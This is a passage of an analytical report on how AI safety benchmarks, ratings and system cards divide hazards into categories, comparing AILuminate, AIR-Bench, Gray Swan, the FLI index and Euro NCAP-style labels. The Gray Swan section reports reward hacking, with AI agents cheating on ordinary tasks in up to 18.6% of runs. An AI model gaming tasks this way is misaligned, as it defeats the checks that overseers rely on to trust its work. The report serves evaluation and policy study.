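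The regulation also treats companies that sell a system differently from those that use it. A business that uses an image generator for lawful work does not break the ban merely because the generator has poor safeguards. The business might still want to check the generator's result in the matching leaf category before buying, because its own staff could misuse it.

### Whether short lists are easier to certify

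Certification is an outside body's confirmation that a product or organisation meets a standard. Short lists of categories should make this easier, because the body has fewer definitions to agree on and can test each category with more prompts. A good product is also less likely to fail by chance. If AIR-Bench set a limit of 10% violations for each of its 314 leaf categories, with 18 prompts in each, a service with a true violation rate of 5% in every category would have virtually no chance of passing them all. With 12 categories and 1,000 prompts in each, it would be virtually certain to pass.

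The chance of a false failure depends on the number of pass lines, not the number of categories. The Chinese standard has 31 risks and is easy to pass because it pools them into one result. A benchmark could test 314 narrow categories, set pass lines only for a dozen broad ones, and use the narrow results only to decide what to investigate.

Broad categories can also make the assessor's work harder. Someone who judges a response for "nonviolent crimes" has to keep many different offences in mind, but there are only a few specific points to check in a request to undress a person in a photograph. A certifier who used narrow categories would need to write more rules, as AIR-Bench does for its automated judge, but might have fewer disputes about how to apply them.

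A short list of risk categories helps little if nobody has agreed how to test for them. In the 2026 regulation, the European Union cites late technical standards as one reason why complying with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems had become more burdensome than expected. A company seeking certification may find 30 categories with agreed tests easier to deal with than four without them.

Some certificates depend little on how hazards are divided. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check, for example, that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and has procedures for dealing with them. They do not need to score a chatbot on a fixed list of hazards. The certificate is good evidence that a supplier has procedures, but a buyer cannot use it to find out how often the supplier's chatbot gives away private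 data.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is closer to benchmarking because it deals with testing AI systems. Standards for testing methods can help two laboratories get the same result from the same system, but someone still has to decide which hazards to test. A laboratory could follow a sound method with either a dozen categories or several hundred.

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, often by operating other software. It combines an audit of a company's safeguards with technical tests. The standard has six broad areas, including security, safety, and data and privacy, and within these a company defines a risk taxonomy for its own product. This suits agents, since a customer-service agent that can issue refunds fails in different ways from a coding agent. It also means that buyers can compare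 certificates by broad area, but the categories within each area may differ.

The evidence for short lists is therefore weaker than their popularity in official texts might suggest. Short lists make it cheaper to set a reliable pass line for every category, but they don't make the tests more relevant to a particular law. None of these texts or standards directly compares the cost of certifying one system under a short list and a long one.

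### The cost of changing the categories

Lawmakers can add new prohibitions quickly. The nudification ban was not in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the negotiating position that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted in March 2026. The ban began to apply less than nine months later. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so a benchmark designer who wrote a matching category today might soon have to adjust it.

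Changing a list takes a lot of work once many companies depend on it. If the Chinese authorities added a tenth kind of discrimination on the same terms as the other nine, each company would need at least 50 new test questions, 20 questions that its service should refuse and 100 keywords for its filters. It would also need to extend its classifiers and its procedures for identifying risks. One company could probably do this in a few days, but every provider would have to do it, and assessors would have to check the results.

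A change in the categories can also make a company fail even if its product stays the same. Suppose a service passes 92% of a 2,000-question bank, and the authorities add 50 questions on a new risk. If the service fails all 50, its pass rate falls to 89.8%, just below the required 90%. The lower score may be justified, because the service has a fault that the old test missed. But if a buyer compared it with a competitor's score from the previous year, part of the difference would come from the change in the test.

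Other organisations may also build on a list. Chio, Song and colleagues at the Korea AI Safety Institute compiled a guidebook from the EU code of practice and related materials. A change to the code's four risks would make such guides out of date, along with any crosswalks and purchasing forms based on them.

Under the Chinese texts, the questions change more often than the categories, which reduces these problems. Companies are supposed to update their question banks at least once a month, while the list of 31 risks stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 versions. Four of the 31 are catch-all risks, such as "other types of discriminatory content", which can cover new hazards without a formal revision. But a new hazard may remain in a catch-all category, with a handful of questions and no separate result, long after it has become common.

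A hierarchy could also limit the disruption. A publisher could keep a dozen broad categories fixed and add a subcategory for nudification under one of them when the law changed. For the first year, it could report results for the new subcategory separately without counting them towards the pass mark, which would give companies time to repair their systems and testers time to find badly written prompts. Each certificate would state which version of the taxonomy was used. The Standardization Administration of China already requires companies to have a procedure for reassessing a service after an important model update, and a certifier could move the product to the new taxonomy version at the same time.

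## Category detail in published reports for buyers, the public and developers

Publishers that set no pass mark can choose how much detail to print, and most use short lists. In seven current reports and ratings, the number of main headings ranges from three to nine.

The publishers' agreement on short lists is weak evidence that such lists serve readers well, because the publishers borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute's company grades draw on two Stanford benchmarks. Gray Swan, which tests AI models, supported the risk taxonomy published by Artificial Analysis, which compares models for buyers. The two firms use almost the same five headings for everyday risks. A format can also spread because it is cheap to produce or fits on a screen.

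### One safety score for business buyers

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index aims to help users and decision-makers choose the most appropriate models for their uses. Each model gets a single score from five tests. Four are adapted from public tests, and the company wrote the fifth to check whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting round them.

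The tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the first. A model therefore can't get a top score by refusing everything.

The combined score can still hide a difference that matters to a buyer. Suppose refusals count for two-thirds of the score. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3%, and so would a model that refuses 88% and answers 92%. The second model complies with 12 times as many harmful requests. A chatbot for teenagers should probably use the first, while a security firm whose staff often ask about malware might prefer the second. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, which would let a buyer tell these two models apart.

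The company released the index with an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft and with support from 24 other organisations. The taxonomy has five areas, with 15 risk types as examples. The index covers four of them.

| Risk area | Scored now | Left for later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive cyber | Malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies |
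| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal data, disclosure of training data, model theft |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons and explosives | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Human–AI interaction | None | Deception, dark patterns, sycophancy |
| Bias | None | AI profiling, marginalisation |

Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because so much depends on context. This makes the single score easier to defend. Nearly all buyers agree that a model should refuse to help build a chemical weapon, but they might disagree about what counts as a biased answer, so a score that included bias would depend on the view the testers adopted.

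The same choice makes the index less useful for many ordinary business decisions. The index has no score for data protection, so it cannot tell a bank whether a chatbot will reveal customers' details. It also does not answer the questions of a recruiter worried about bias, or a company whose AI agent could make harmful calls to other software. All three can use the index to rule out a model that readily helps with hacking or weapons, but the models on their shortlists may not differ on those risks.

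A buyer whose main concern is one of the four scored harms is better served, but the total still combines that harm with the other three. The developer of a wellbeing app, for example, needs the self-harm result and the number of prompts it is based on, because a high total could come mostly from good results on weapons and hacking.

Some of the underlying tests are divided more finely than the index. The original version of FORTRESS, one of the four public tests, has 1,010 prompts in three domains (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, *FORTRESS*). An automated judge checks each response against four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt. If the prompts were spread evenly, each domain would have about 337, enough to estimate a 10% failure rate to within about three percentage points. A buyer could therefore ask for results by domain without needing a new test.

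Buyers also need to check that the tested system resembles the one they will use. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. A company that added its own filters to an open-weight model might see far fewer failures than the index implies. Splitting the score into more hazard categories would not correct for this difference.

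Safety ratings differ in what they cover. EuroSafeAI, a research group, gives an overall grade that weights all its dimensions equally. Its tests cover political bias, historical revisionism and human rights, and its *Research Output* lists the papers behind them. Several of the subjects tested call for the kind of judgment that Artificial Analysis avoids, so two overall safety grades can have almost no subject matter in common.

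The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a rating of more than 40 models that comes closer to what the bank needs. It gives each model a letter grade from A to F and separate ratings for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The privacy rating covers whether a model will ask for personal data or leak training data. Only one of the six ratings is about harmful content, so the system is broad but gives little detail on hazards. Its tests include at least 200 adversarial prompts per model. Even if all 200 dealt with one hazard and the model failed none, its true violation rate could still be about 1.5%.

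### Company grades for the public

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies, rather than individual models, in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence on 37 indicators and gave letter grades for the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

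| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Current harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
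| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

The overall grades could easily mislead someone choosing a chatbot. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but both did better than Meta on current harms, the domain closest to how products behave. Even in that domain, only four of the nine indicators are benchmark results. The other five cover watermarking, user privacy, safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, the company's record on safety incidents and its military work.

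A company's overall grade loses most of the detail in AIR-Bench, whose 314 leaf categories become one of nine indicators in one of six domains. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted the indicators equally, AIR-Bench would account for 1/54 of the overall grade, or a little under 2%, and all four benchmark indicators together for about 7%.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+, which fell to a C in the next edition because the company's score dropped by 0.03, just past the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but its grade stayed the same. If five reviewers had graded each domain, three of them could have caused OpenAI's drop by each marking one domain one step lower. The institute had also added a panel member and two indicators, so the change is poor evidence that OpenAI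 became less safe. Readers can see from the published scores how small the drop was, but the letters alone would mislead them.

The index suits its stated purpose. In the index's two-page version, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to make companies' safety practices comparable and create reputational pressure for higher standards. Six domain grades are enough for a journalist or an investor to ask why a company got an F in governance, and a business could question a supplier in the same way. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that a strong score for disclosure or governance does not show how a model will behave.

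The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also says its "current harms" domain probably understates real harm, because benchmarks miss problems such as AI-associated psychosis and the erosion of users' independent thinking. Adding leaf categories to the benchmarks would not fill those gaps.

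Many people will hear about such reports only from the news. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports one of the institute's qualitative findings, while eWeek's uses the overall grades. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, covers what appears to be Gray Swan's tracker and emphasises that open-weight models did worst. None of these three headlines names a hazard. A fourth, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), does name a risk but may be harder for a general reader to understand, because "High" means that the model has more of a potentially dangerous ability, not that it is safer. Four headlines are too few to generalise from.

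Parents have the narrower question of whether a product is suitable for a child of a certain age. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rates AI products with that question in mind. A product rating can take account of age settings and parental controls, which a test of the underlying model would miss. It might need only one label per age group and a sentence giving the main reason. A company grade is a poor substitute because one company can sell products as different as a homework helper and a coding agent.

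### Technical reports by risk area and by test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is for readers who want to know which test produced a result. It covers nine risk areas with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Five areas are general risks: security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias. The other four are catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

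For each recent model, the front page shows a few separate results instead of one total. Lower percentages are better.

| Result | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse safeguards | 5.7% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | 6.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Reward hacking | 8.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Number of results in the full report | 8 | 16 | 9 |

The percentages measure more than one thing. For chemical and biological misuse, they are the chance that one attempt to get around a model's safeguards will succeed. For reward hacking, the percentage is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Adding these together would make no sense, which is a good reason to report them separately.

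An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at chemical misuse would give about a 13% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some requests may never work. For someone assessing this threat, the number of attempts matters more than a finer division of chemical hazards.

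The tracker also shows that company grades can leave out large differences between a company's models. Google DeepMind's C would not help a buyer choose between Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which were released in the same month, even though Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Coverage is uneven. The chemical and biological tests have results for 54 models, but the reward-hacking test has results for only 20. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has twice as many results as Neon's. A reader could mistake a missing result for a clean one, so a table with many categories should mark its gaps clearly. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to stop them getting into training data, so developers can learn from the tracker that a model is weak on biological misuse, but not which requests it handles badly.

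HELM Safety, Stanford's suite of five tests, has six risk categories, but these mostly describe what the tests cover, and the published scores are for each test. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues list the risks that each test addresses. Regrouping their list by risk shows how the tests and categories overlap.

| Risk category | Tests that cover it |
|---|---|
| Violence | SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, Anthropic Red Team, XSTest |
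| Discrimination | BBQ, Anthropic Red Team, XSTest |
| Fraud | HarmBench, XSTest |
| Sexual content | SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team |
| Harassment | HarmBench, Anthropic Red Team |
| Deception | HarmBench, Anthropic Red Team |

A buyer interested in fraud cannot get a fraud rate by averaging HarmBench and XSTest, because both also cover violence. Harassment and deception share the same two tests, so no calculation from the test scores could separate them. Someone would have to sort the individual prompts by subject, which researchers can do with the released data but a procurement officer probably won't.

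Reporting scores by test helps technical readers see when a test has stopped being informative. The database entries for Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* mark all three as saturated. Merging these tests with HarmBench into category scores would make it harder to see that HarmBench accounts for most of the remaining differences between models.

HELM Safety, launched in November 2024, also addressed the lack of published scores for different models on the same tests. The table of earlier results in Kaiyom and colleagues covers 24 models and five tests. Developers or the tests' creators had published full, up-to-date results for only 17 of the 120 combinations. A common taxonomy could not have helped a buyer compare models whose developers had run different tests.

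### Categories in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. These cards contain some of the best evidence that category results can reveal a fault that a total score hides.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card's appendix, almost all of this 1.4-point gap came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The failure rate in that category rose by at least 20 points but the total changed by only 1.4, so the category can have had at most about 7% of the weight. Anyone who saw only the totals would have thought the model had become slightly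 worse in general.

Anthropic had added the category for that release. It also split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged child grooming and sexualisation into one evaluation. Changes like these make it harder to follow a hazard from one card to the next. A fair comparison was possible here because the older model also had results in the new category.

The new category remained useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for the previous Opus model, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. The card's summary describes performance as broadly comparable and names the subjects that changed. This is a sensible way to summarise many categories for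 a busy reader, although some of the largest changes will be due to chance. Anthropic notes that a small drop on election integrity was within the margin of error.

Anthropic has not always put subject categories in its main table. In August 2025, it tested Claude Opus 4.1 on a wide range of subjects in its usage policy, but the table of harmless response rates broke down the overall rate of 98.76% by whether the model used extended thinking. So Anthropic had finer data than that table showed.

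The cards' layout has since become more stable. In a card from early 2026, Anthropic grouped child safety with suicide and eating disorders under user wellbeing and gave ambiguous requests their own section. The later card for Claude Sonnet 5 has four groups: harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and bias and integrity. Another Anthropic card has the same headings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives section numbers for the November card that also fit this layout.

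OpenAI mostly arranges its results by situation. The main safety headings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include challenging prompts, users under 18, AI agents, images, jailbreaks (attempts to get round safeguards) and prompt injection, in which text from elsewhere hijacks a model. The headings change slightly between releases. The update for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds a mental-health benchmark and has no heading for agents under its main safety tests. The agents heading returns later the same month in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

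Similar headings in the two companies' cards can refer to different things. OpenAI reports results for users under 18, while Anthropic's child safety evaluations have included grooming and the sexualisation of children, which are hazards whatever the user's age. A parent comparing the two companies could easily mistake them for the same category.

Companies' reports can cover the same categories but measure them differently. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's measures for mental health and self-harm record only whether a response broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. Two companies with different policies could therefore mark the same response differently, and splitting mental health into ten subcategories would not make their figures comparable.

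For the most severe risks, developers track a few broad categories and use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, as EconoTimes reports, but only one of them, Astra, reached High for self-improvement. Most of the detail under each category describes evidence, including separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels of biological capability. This detail suits a release decision because the company must decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

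A comparison with other lists shows how hard it would be to build a crosswalk even at this broad level.

| List | Chemical and biological | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | One risk, with radiological and nuclear | Separate risk | Separate risk | Separate risk |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | One tracked category | Tracked category | Not a tracked category | Nearest is AI self-improvement |
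| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | One area with two thresholds | Separate evaluations | Test of influence campaigns | AI research ability and misalignment |
| Gray Swan | Two risk areas | Nearest is security, a general risk | Separate risk area | Separate risk area |
| Artificial Analysis | Scored, with radiological, nuclear and explosives | Scored | Left out | Not among the examples |

The lists agree best on chemical and biological weapons, but the results measure different things. OpenAI rates what a model could help someone do, while Gray Swan measures how often the model's safeguards fail. GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore have a High rating from OpenAI and a low failure rate of 1.4% for chemical misuse from Gray Swan. A regulator would want both results, since weak safeguards matter more on a model with dangerous abilities.

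Buyers can compare different developers' models more easily when an outside tester evaluates them. Gray Swan's results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra come from the same tests, with the same rules for what counts as a failure, so they are directly comparable. Developers' cards are more useful for following one company's models over time, especially if the developer retests the old model whenever it changes a category.

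## Single benchmarks that report at several levels

Layered reporting publishes one set of benchmark results at several levels of detail, each for a different reader. It saves a tester from paying for separate benchmarks for engineers, regulators and buyers that would give much the same answers. MLCommons already does this to some extent with AILuminate. It publishes an overall grade and 12 hazard grades for each system, and developers can read the failing prompts in its practice test. In February 2026, MLCommons announced a programme that would add a simpler layer on top.

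### The AILuminate Global Assurance Program

MLCommons announced the programme with backing from a coalition that includes KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons argues that management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 don't specify measurements that would show whether a model stays within acceptable limits. The programme, which has three parts, is meant to supply those measurements.

| Part | Plan | Main readers |
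|---|---|---|
| Build | Private benchmarks to run before and after release, with practice tests for tuning and an official test for verified results | Developers and their compliance teams |
| Show | A Risk Label that condenses the benchmark results | Decision-makers and non-specialists |
| Scale | A framework for versions by region, language and industry | Organisations that answer to several regulators |

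The testing part needed little new machinery. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the AILuminate test that developers could already use in 2025.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Results publishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private panel of models | No |
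| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private panel of models | Yes |

Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a developer may link to its official results or state its top-level grade, but may not publish anything from the practice tests. A sales brochure will therefore usually give only the overall grade, and a buyer has to follow the link to find the grade for privacy.

MLCommons does not appear to have released the Risk Label. In September 2026 the menu on its home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, listed safety, jailbreak, agentic and multimodal benchmarks but not the label or the programme. This is weak evidence, since a pilot might not appear in a menu. MLCommons also did not explain in its announcement how the label would differ from the overall grade, which already condenses everything into five steps. It invited organisations to start citing risk labels when they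 assess vendors, but for now they would have to cite the grade.

Work on regional versions has progressed further. In *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), MLCommons promised researchers a first culturally specific release by the summer. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presented it in July, with 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, and local experts wrote the prompts instead of adapting Western ones.

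Pluralis is a research dataset and not yet a basis for regional grades. The researchers tested three anonymous models, and nearly half of the prompts come from Singapore. Three local people judged each response in a sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, agreement between the judges was above 0.9 in Singapore and Bangladesh but 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. A grade for India would therefore be much less certain than one for Singapore, even with the same number of prompts.

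The main benchmark has moved more slowly. In June 2026, MLCommons had public grades for English and French and was still developing support for Chinese and Hindi. Industry versions seem to be at an even earlier stage. The September menu lists a working group on financial services but no benchmark for that sector.

### Stars, area scores and crash tests

MLCommons presents car-safety ratings as a precedent for its work. Among these, Euro NCAP, which tests new cars sold in Europe, is the best-known example of reporting at several levels. It publishes a rating of up to five stars, a score for each of four areas, and the results of individual tests. A shopper in a hurry can read only the star rating, while an engineer can look up the result of a single crash test.

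Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment* (2026) sets limits for the star ratings and prerequisites that link parts of the assessment, so the stars are more than an average of the areas. Under the previous scheme, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, a car needed a minimum score in all four areas to get five stars, so excellent protection for adults could not fully make up for poor protection for pedestrians.

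An AI label could follow the same principle by capping the overall grade at one grade above the system's worst hazard grade. A system that would otherwise get Excellent overall but has a Poor for child sexual exploitation would then get Fair. However, one unlucky hazard grade out of 12 could lower a good system's overall grade, so the rule needs hazard grades based on plenty of prompts.

Euro NCAP replaced its four rating areas in 2026. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes the areas used since 2009, which were adult occupants, child occupants, vulnerable road users and safety assistance. The new areas follow the course of a crash: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Child protection no longer has its own area, so a parent who used to compare cars on that score now has to look at the lower-level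 scores. The change would have been more disruptive if Euro NCAP had published only the area scores.

The scheme also limits how often such changes happen. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* (2025), the tests stay the same for three years, and a car's rating lasts for the rest of that period and the next two periods, which is between six and nine years depending on when Euro NCAP tested the car. AI developers change their products far more often. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by tying each result from an early version of AILuminate to one exact system. A developer that changes the system's standing instructions or refusal mechanism must present the new system as untested.

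### When most products reach the top grade

According to MLCommons, rigorous testing raised the market share of five-star cars from almost nothing to more than 86% "in a large market over several decades". MLCommons does not name the market or the years, and gives no source.

Taken at face value, the figure means that far more people ended up in cars that met a demanding standard, if the tests stayed equally hard. The ratings may not have caused the whole increase, since new laws and cheaper technology also made cars safer. The share also rises whenever buyers switch to five-star models, even if no manufacturer improves a car. But with so many five-star cars, the stars are less useful for telling cars apart. If someone picked two cars at random from that market, both would have five stars about 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86). The stars would then be useful mainly for avoiding the worst cars,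 and a buyer would need the area scores to choose between the others.

The EU met the same problem with its energy label. It had extended the scale for fridges from A up to A+++, and so many products reached the top classes that the letters no longer helped shoppers much. In March 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for fridges, washing machines and several other products, with limits strict enough to leave class A almost empty at first. Under its 2017 regulation on energy labels, the EU reviews a scale again when further technical progress is likely and an estimated 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% are in the top two classes. A top class with 86% of sales would have passed the 30% threshold long before.

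The energy label also gives shoppers and inspectors different amounts of detail about the same product. A code printed on the label leads to a public database with a fuller information sheet for each product. Manufacturers file technical documents under the same product entry, in a part of the database that only the authorities can open.

AI benchmarks can reach this point within a few years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models received ratings of Very Good or Good on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get round its safeguards. A harder test could therefore separate models that now share a grade, and may be more useful than moving the boundaries between grades.

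AILuminate's relative grades can also shift without any formal rescaling. A system with a violation rate of 0.6% is graded Good against a reference rate of 1%, but would drop to Fair if MLCommons later adopted a safer reference with a rate of 0.3%. Publishing the violation rate below the grade would let readers see that the system had not become more dangerous, provided the prompts and the judge stayed the same.

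### One set of records and three reports

A tester that reports at several levels needs to store results at the finest level anyone will use. For each response, it could record the prompt's narrowest category, the judge's verdict, and the versions of the system, the judge and the taxonomy. It can then calculate the rate for a broad category from the records below it. The tester should store counts as well as percentages, because a 2% rate from 50 prompts and a 2% rate from 1,000 need different weights when combined.

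A strict hierarchy puts each prompt in only one category, so prompts on a subject that matters to some readers can end up in several different categories. The taxonomy in Vidgen and colleagues has three levels and a set of rules for overlaps. Sexual crimes against children go under child sexual exploitation, physical abuse of children under violent crimes, and child labour under nonviolent crimes. Each rule is reasonable, but a company building an app for schools would have to collect results on harm to children from three categories.

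Vidgen and colleagues were considering tags for later versions, which would let a prompt belong to several hazard categories at once. For example, a prompt about child labour could stay under nonviolent crimes and also have a tag for children.

The following invented test has 3,000 prompts in three hazard categories. The last two columns count the prompts with the tag for children.

| Hazard category | Leaf category | Prompts | Violations | Prompts tagged "children" | Violations among them |
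|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Home addresses | 400 | 4 | 100 | 3 |
| Privacy | Financial details | 600 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent crimes | Assault | 500 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Violent crimes | Terrorism | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonviolent crimes | Fraud | 600 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonviolent crimes | Forced labour | 400 | 8 | 200 | 7 |
| **Total** | | 3,000 | 21 | 400 | 12 |

The overall violation rate is 0.7%, and no hazard category is above 1.3%. But the system fails on 3% of the prompts that involve children and only 0.35% of the rest. The tester can produce three reports from the same 3,000 records.

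| Depth | Readers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf categories with tags | Developers | Forced labour has the highest rate of any leaf category (2%), and seven of its eight failures involve children |
| Hazard categories | Buyers and regulators | Privacy 0.6%, violent crimes 0.2%, nonviolent crimes 1.3%; requests involving children 3% |
| Label | The public | Amber, with the words "weaker on requests involving children" |

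The label in this example is green only if the overall rate is below 1% and no hazard category or published tag is above 2%. The overall rate is below 1%, but the label is amber because a category or tag has a rate of 3%. A school can see that reason, and the developer can trace the 3% rate to forced labour and home addresses.

The 12 failures tagged as involving children are already among the 21 in the total, so a reader who added them to the failures in the three hazard categories would count them twice. A publisher can prevent this by listing tags separately and counting each response only once in the total.

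The judge could also tag the response itself. When Pluralis annotators mark a response as culturally inappropriate, they choose one or more categories that it violates. If judges tagged hazards the same way, a response that defames someone and reveals their address could be filed under both defamation and privacy, whatever the prompt was about.

A regulator may need the records grouped differently. If a law covers forced labour, officials could use the leaf rate of 2% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 3.9%), but they would still have to check that the leaf category has the same scope as the law.

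### Machine-readable results

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, propose a standard file called an AI risk manifest, with fixed, software-readable fields for details such as a system's intended use, evaluation results and limitations. A company would fill it in once, and each authority would apply its own rules to the contents. The proposal maps groups of fields to the kinds of duty in the EU's AI Act and to the four functions of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

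For safety benchmarks, the proposal mostly provides a format for reporting results. Its minimum version covers bias, energy use and the origin of data, so somebody would have to add fields for hazard categories. For the invented test above, these fields could hold the six pairs of leaf counts, the tags and the taxonomy version. A procurement website could then show a bank the privacy rate and a school the rate for children without asking the developer for another document.

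A manifest can also have a digital signature, which lets readers check that nobody has changed the numbers since the issuer signed them. Wasi and colleagues point out that this does not make the numbers true. A file reporting an unrepresentative test can still have a valid signature. They want independent auditors to rerun evaluations on the same data, using a digital fingerprint of the dataset to confirm that it is unchanged. This could work even with hidden prompts if the benchmark's publisher released the fingerprint and gave the prompts only to the auditor.

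### A public label from 809 metrics

A new benchmark from MIT and several partners does much of this, though it mainly measures effects on people's well-being rather than the hazards in AILuminate. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on 809 metrics in 48,540 simulated conversations. Readers can filter the platform's rankings by the user's age and trace a total to the metrics and transcripts behind it. The platform launched in October, according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

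Members of the public can start with MIT's *AI Nutrition Label*, which has ten topics with plain names such as "factual accuracy", "healthy AI use" and "safer advice". Most people could probably guess what these topics cover, but not what "nonviolent crimes" covers.

The label also needs to be much coarser than the data, because each metric has too few conversations to judge a model by. Spread evenly, the 48,540 conversations give each model six per metric, and a model that behaved perfectly in all six could still fail 39% of the time. With ten topics of equal size, each model would have about 485 conversations per topic, enough for a useful estimate.

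Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that changing the weights changed the models' rankings. Models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided harmful behaviour but by only 15.9 in how often they showed helpful behaviour, so a total score that combined the two would partly hide the larger gap. ImpactBench shows that one team can publish a label and hundreds of metrics from the same conversations.

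### The work behind each layer

Someone has to write, check and update each level of a report. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft NIST published in July, describes the burdens and aims of this work. The guidance is voluntary and covers documents about AI models and datasets, but much of it applies equally to benchmark reports.

The aims of documenting a model include helping outsiders judge whether it suits their purpose, opening the developer's decisions to examination, and building trust. The drawbacks include staff time and slower releases. Detailed documents can also expose private data or trade secrets and help attackers. For example, a developer can use a table of results for the narrowest risk categories to find a weakness, but an attacker could use the same table to decide where to start.

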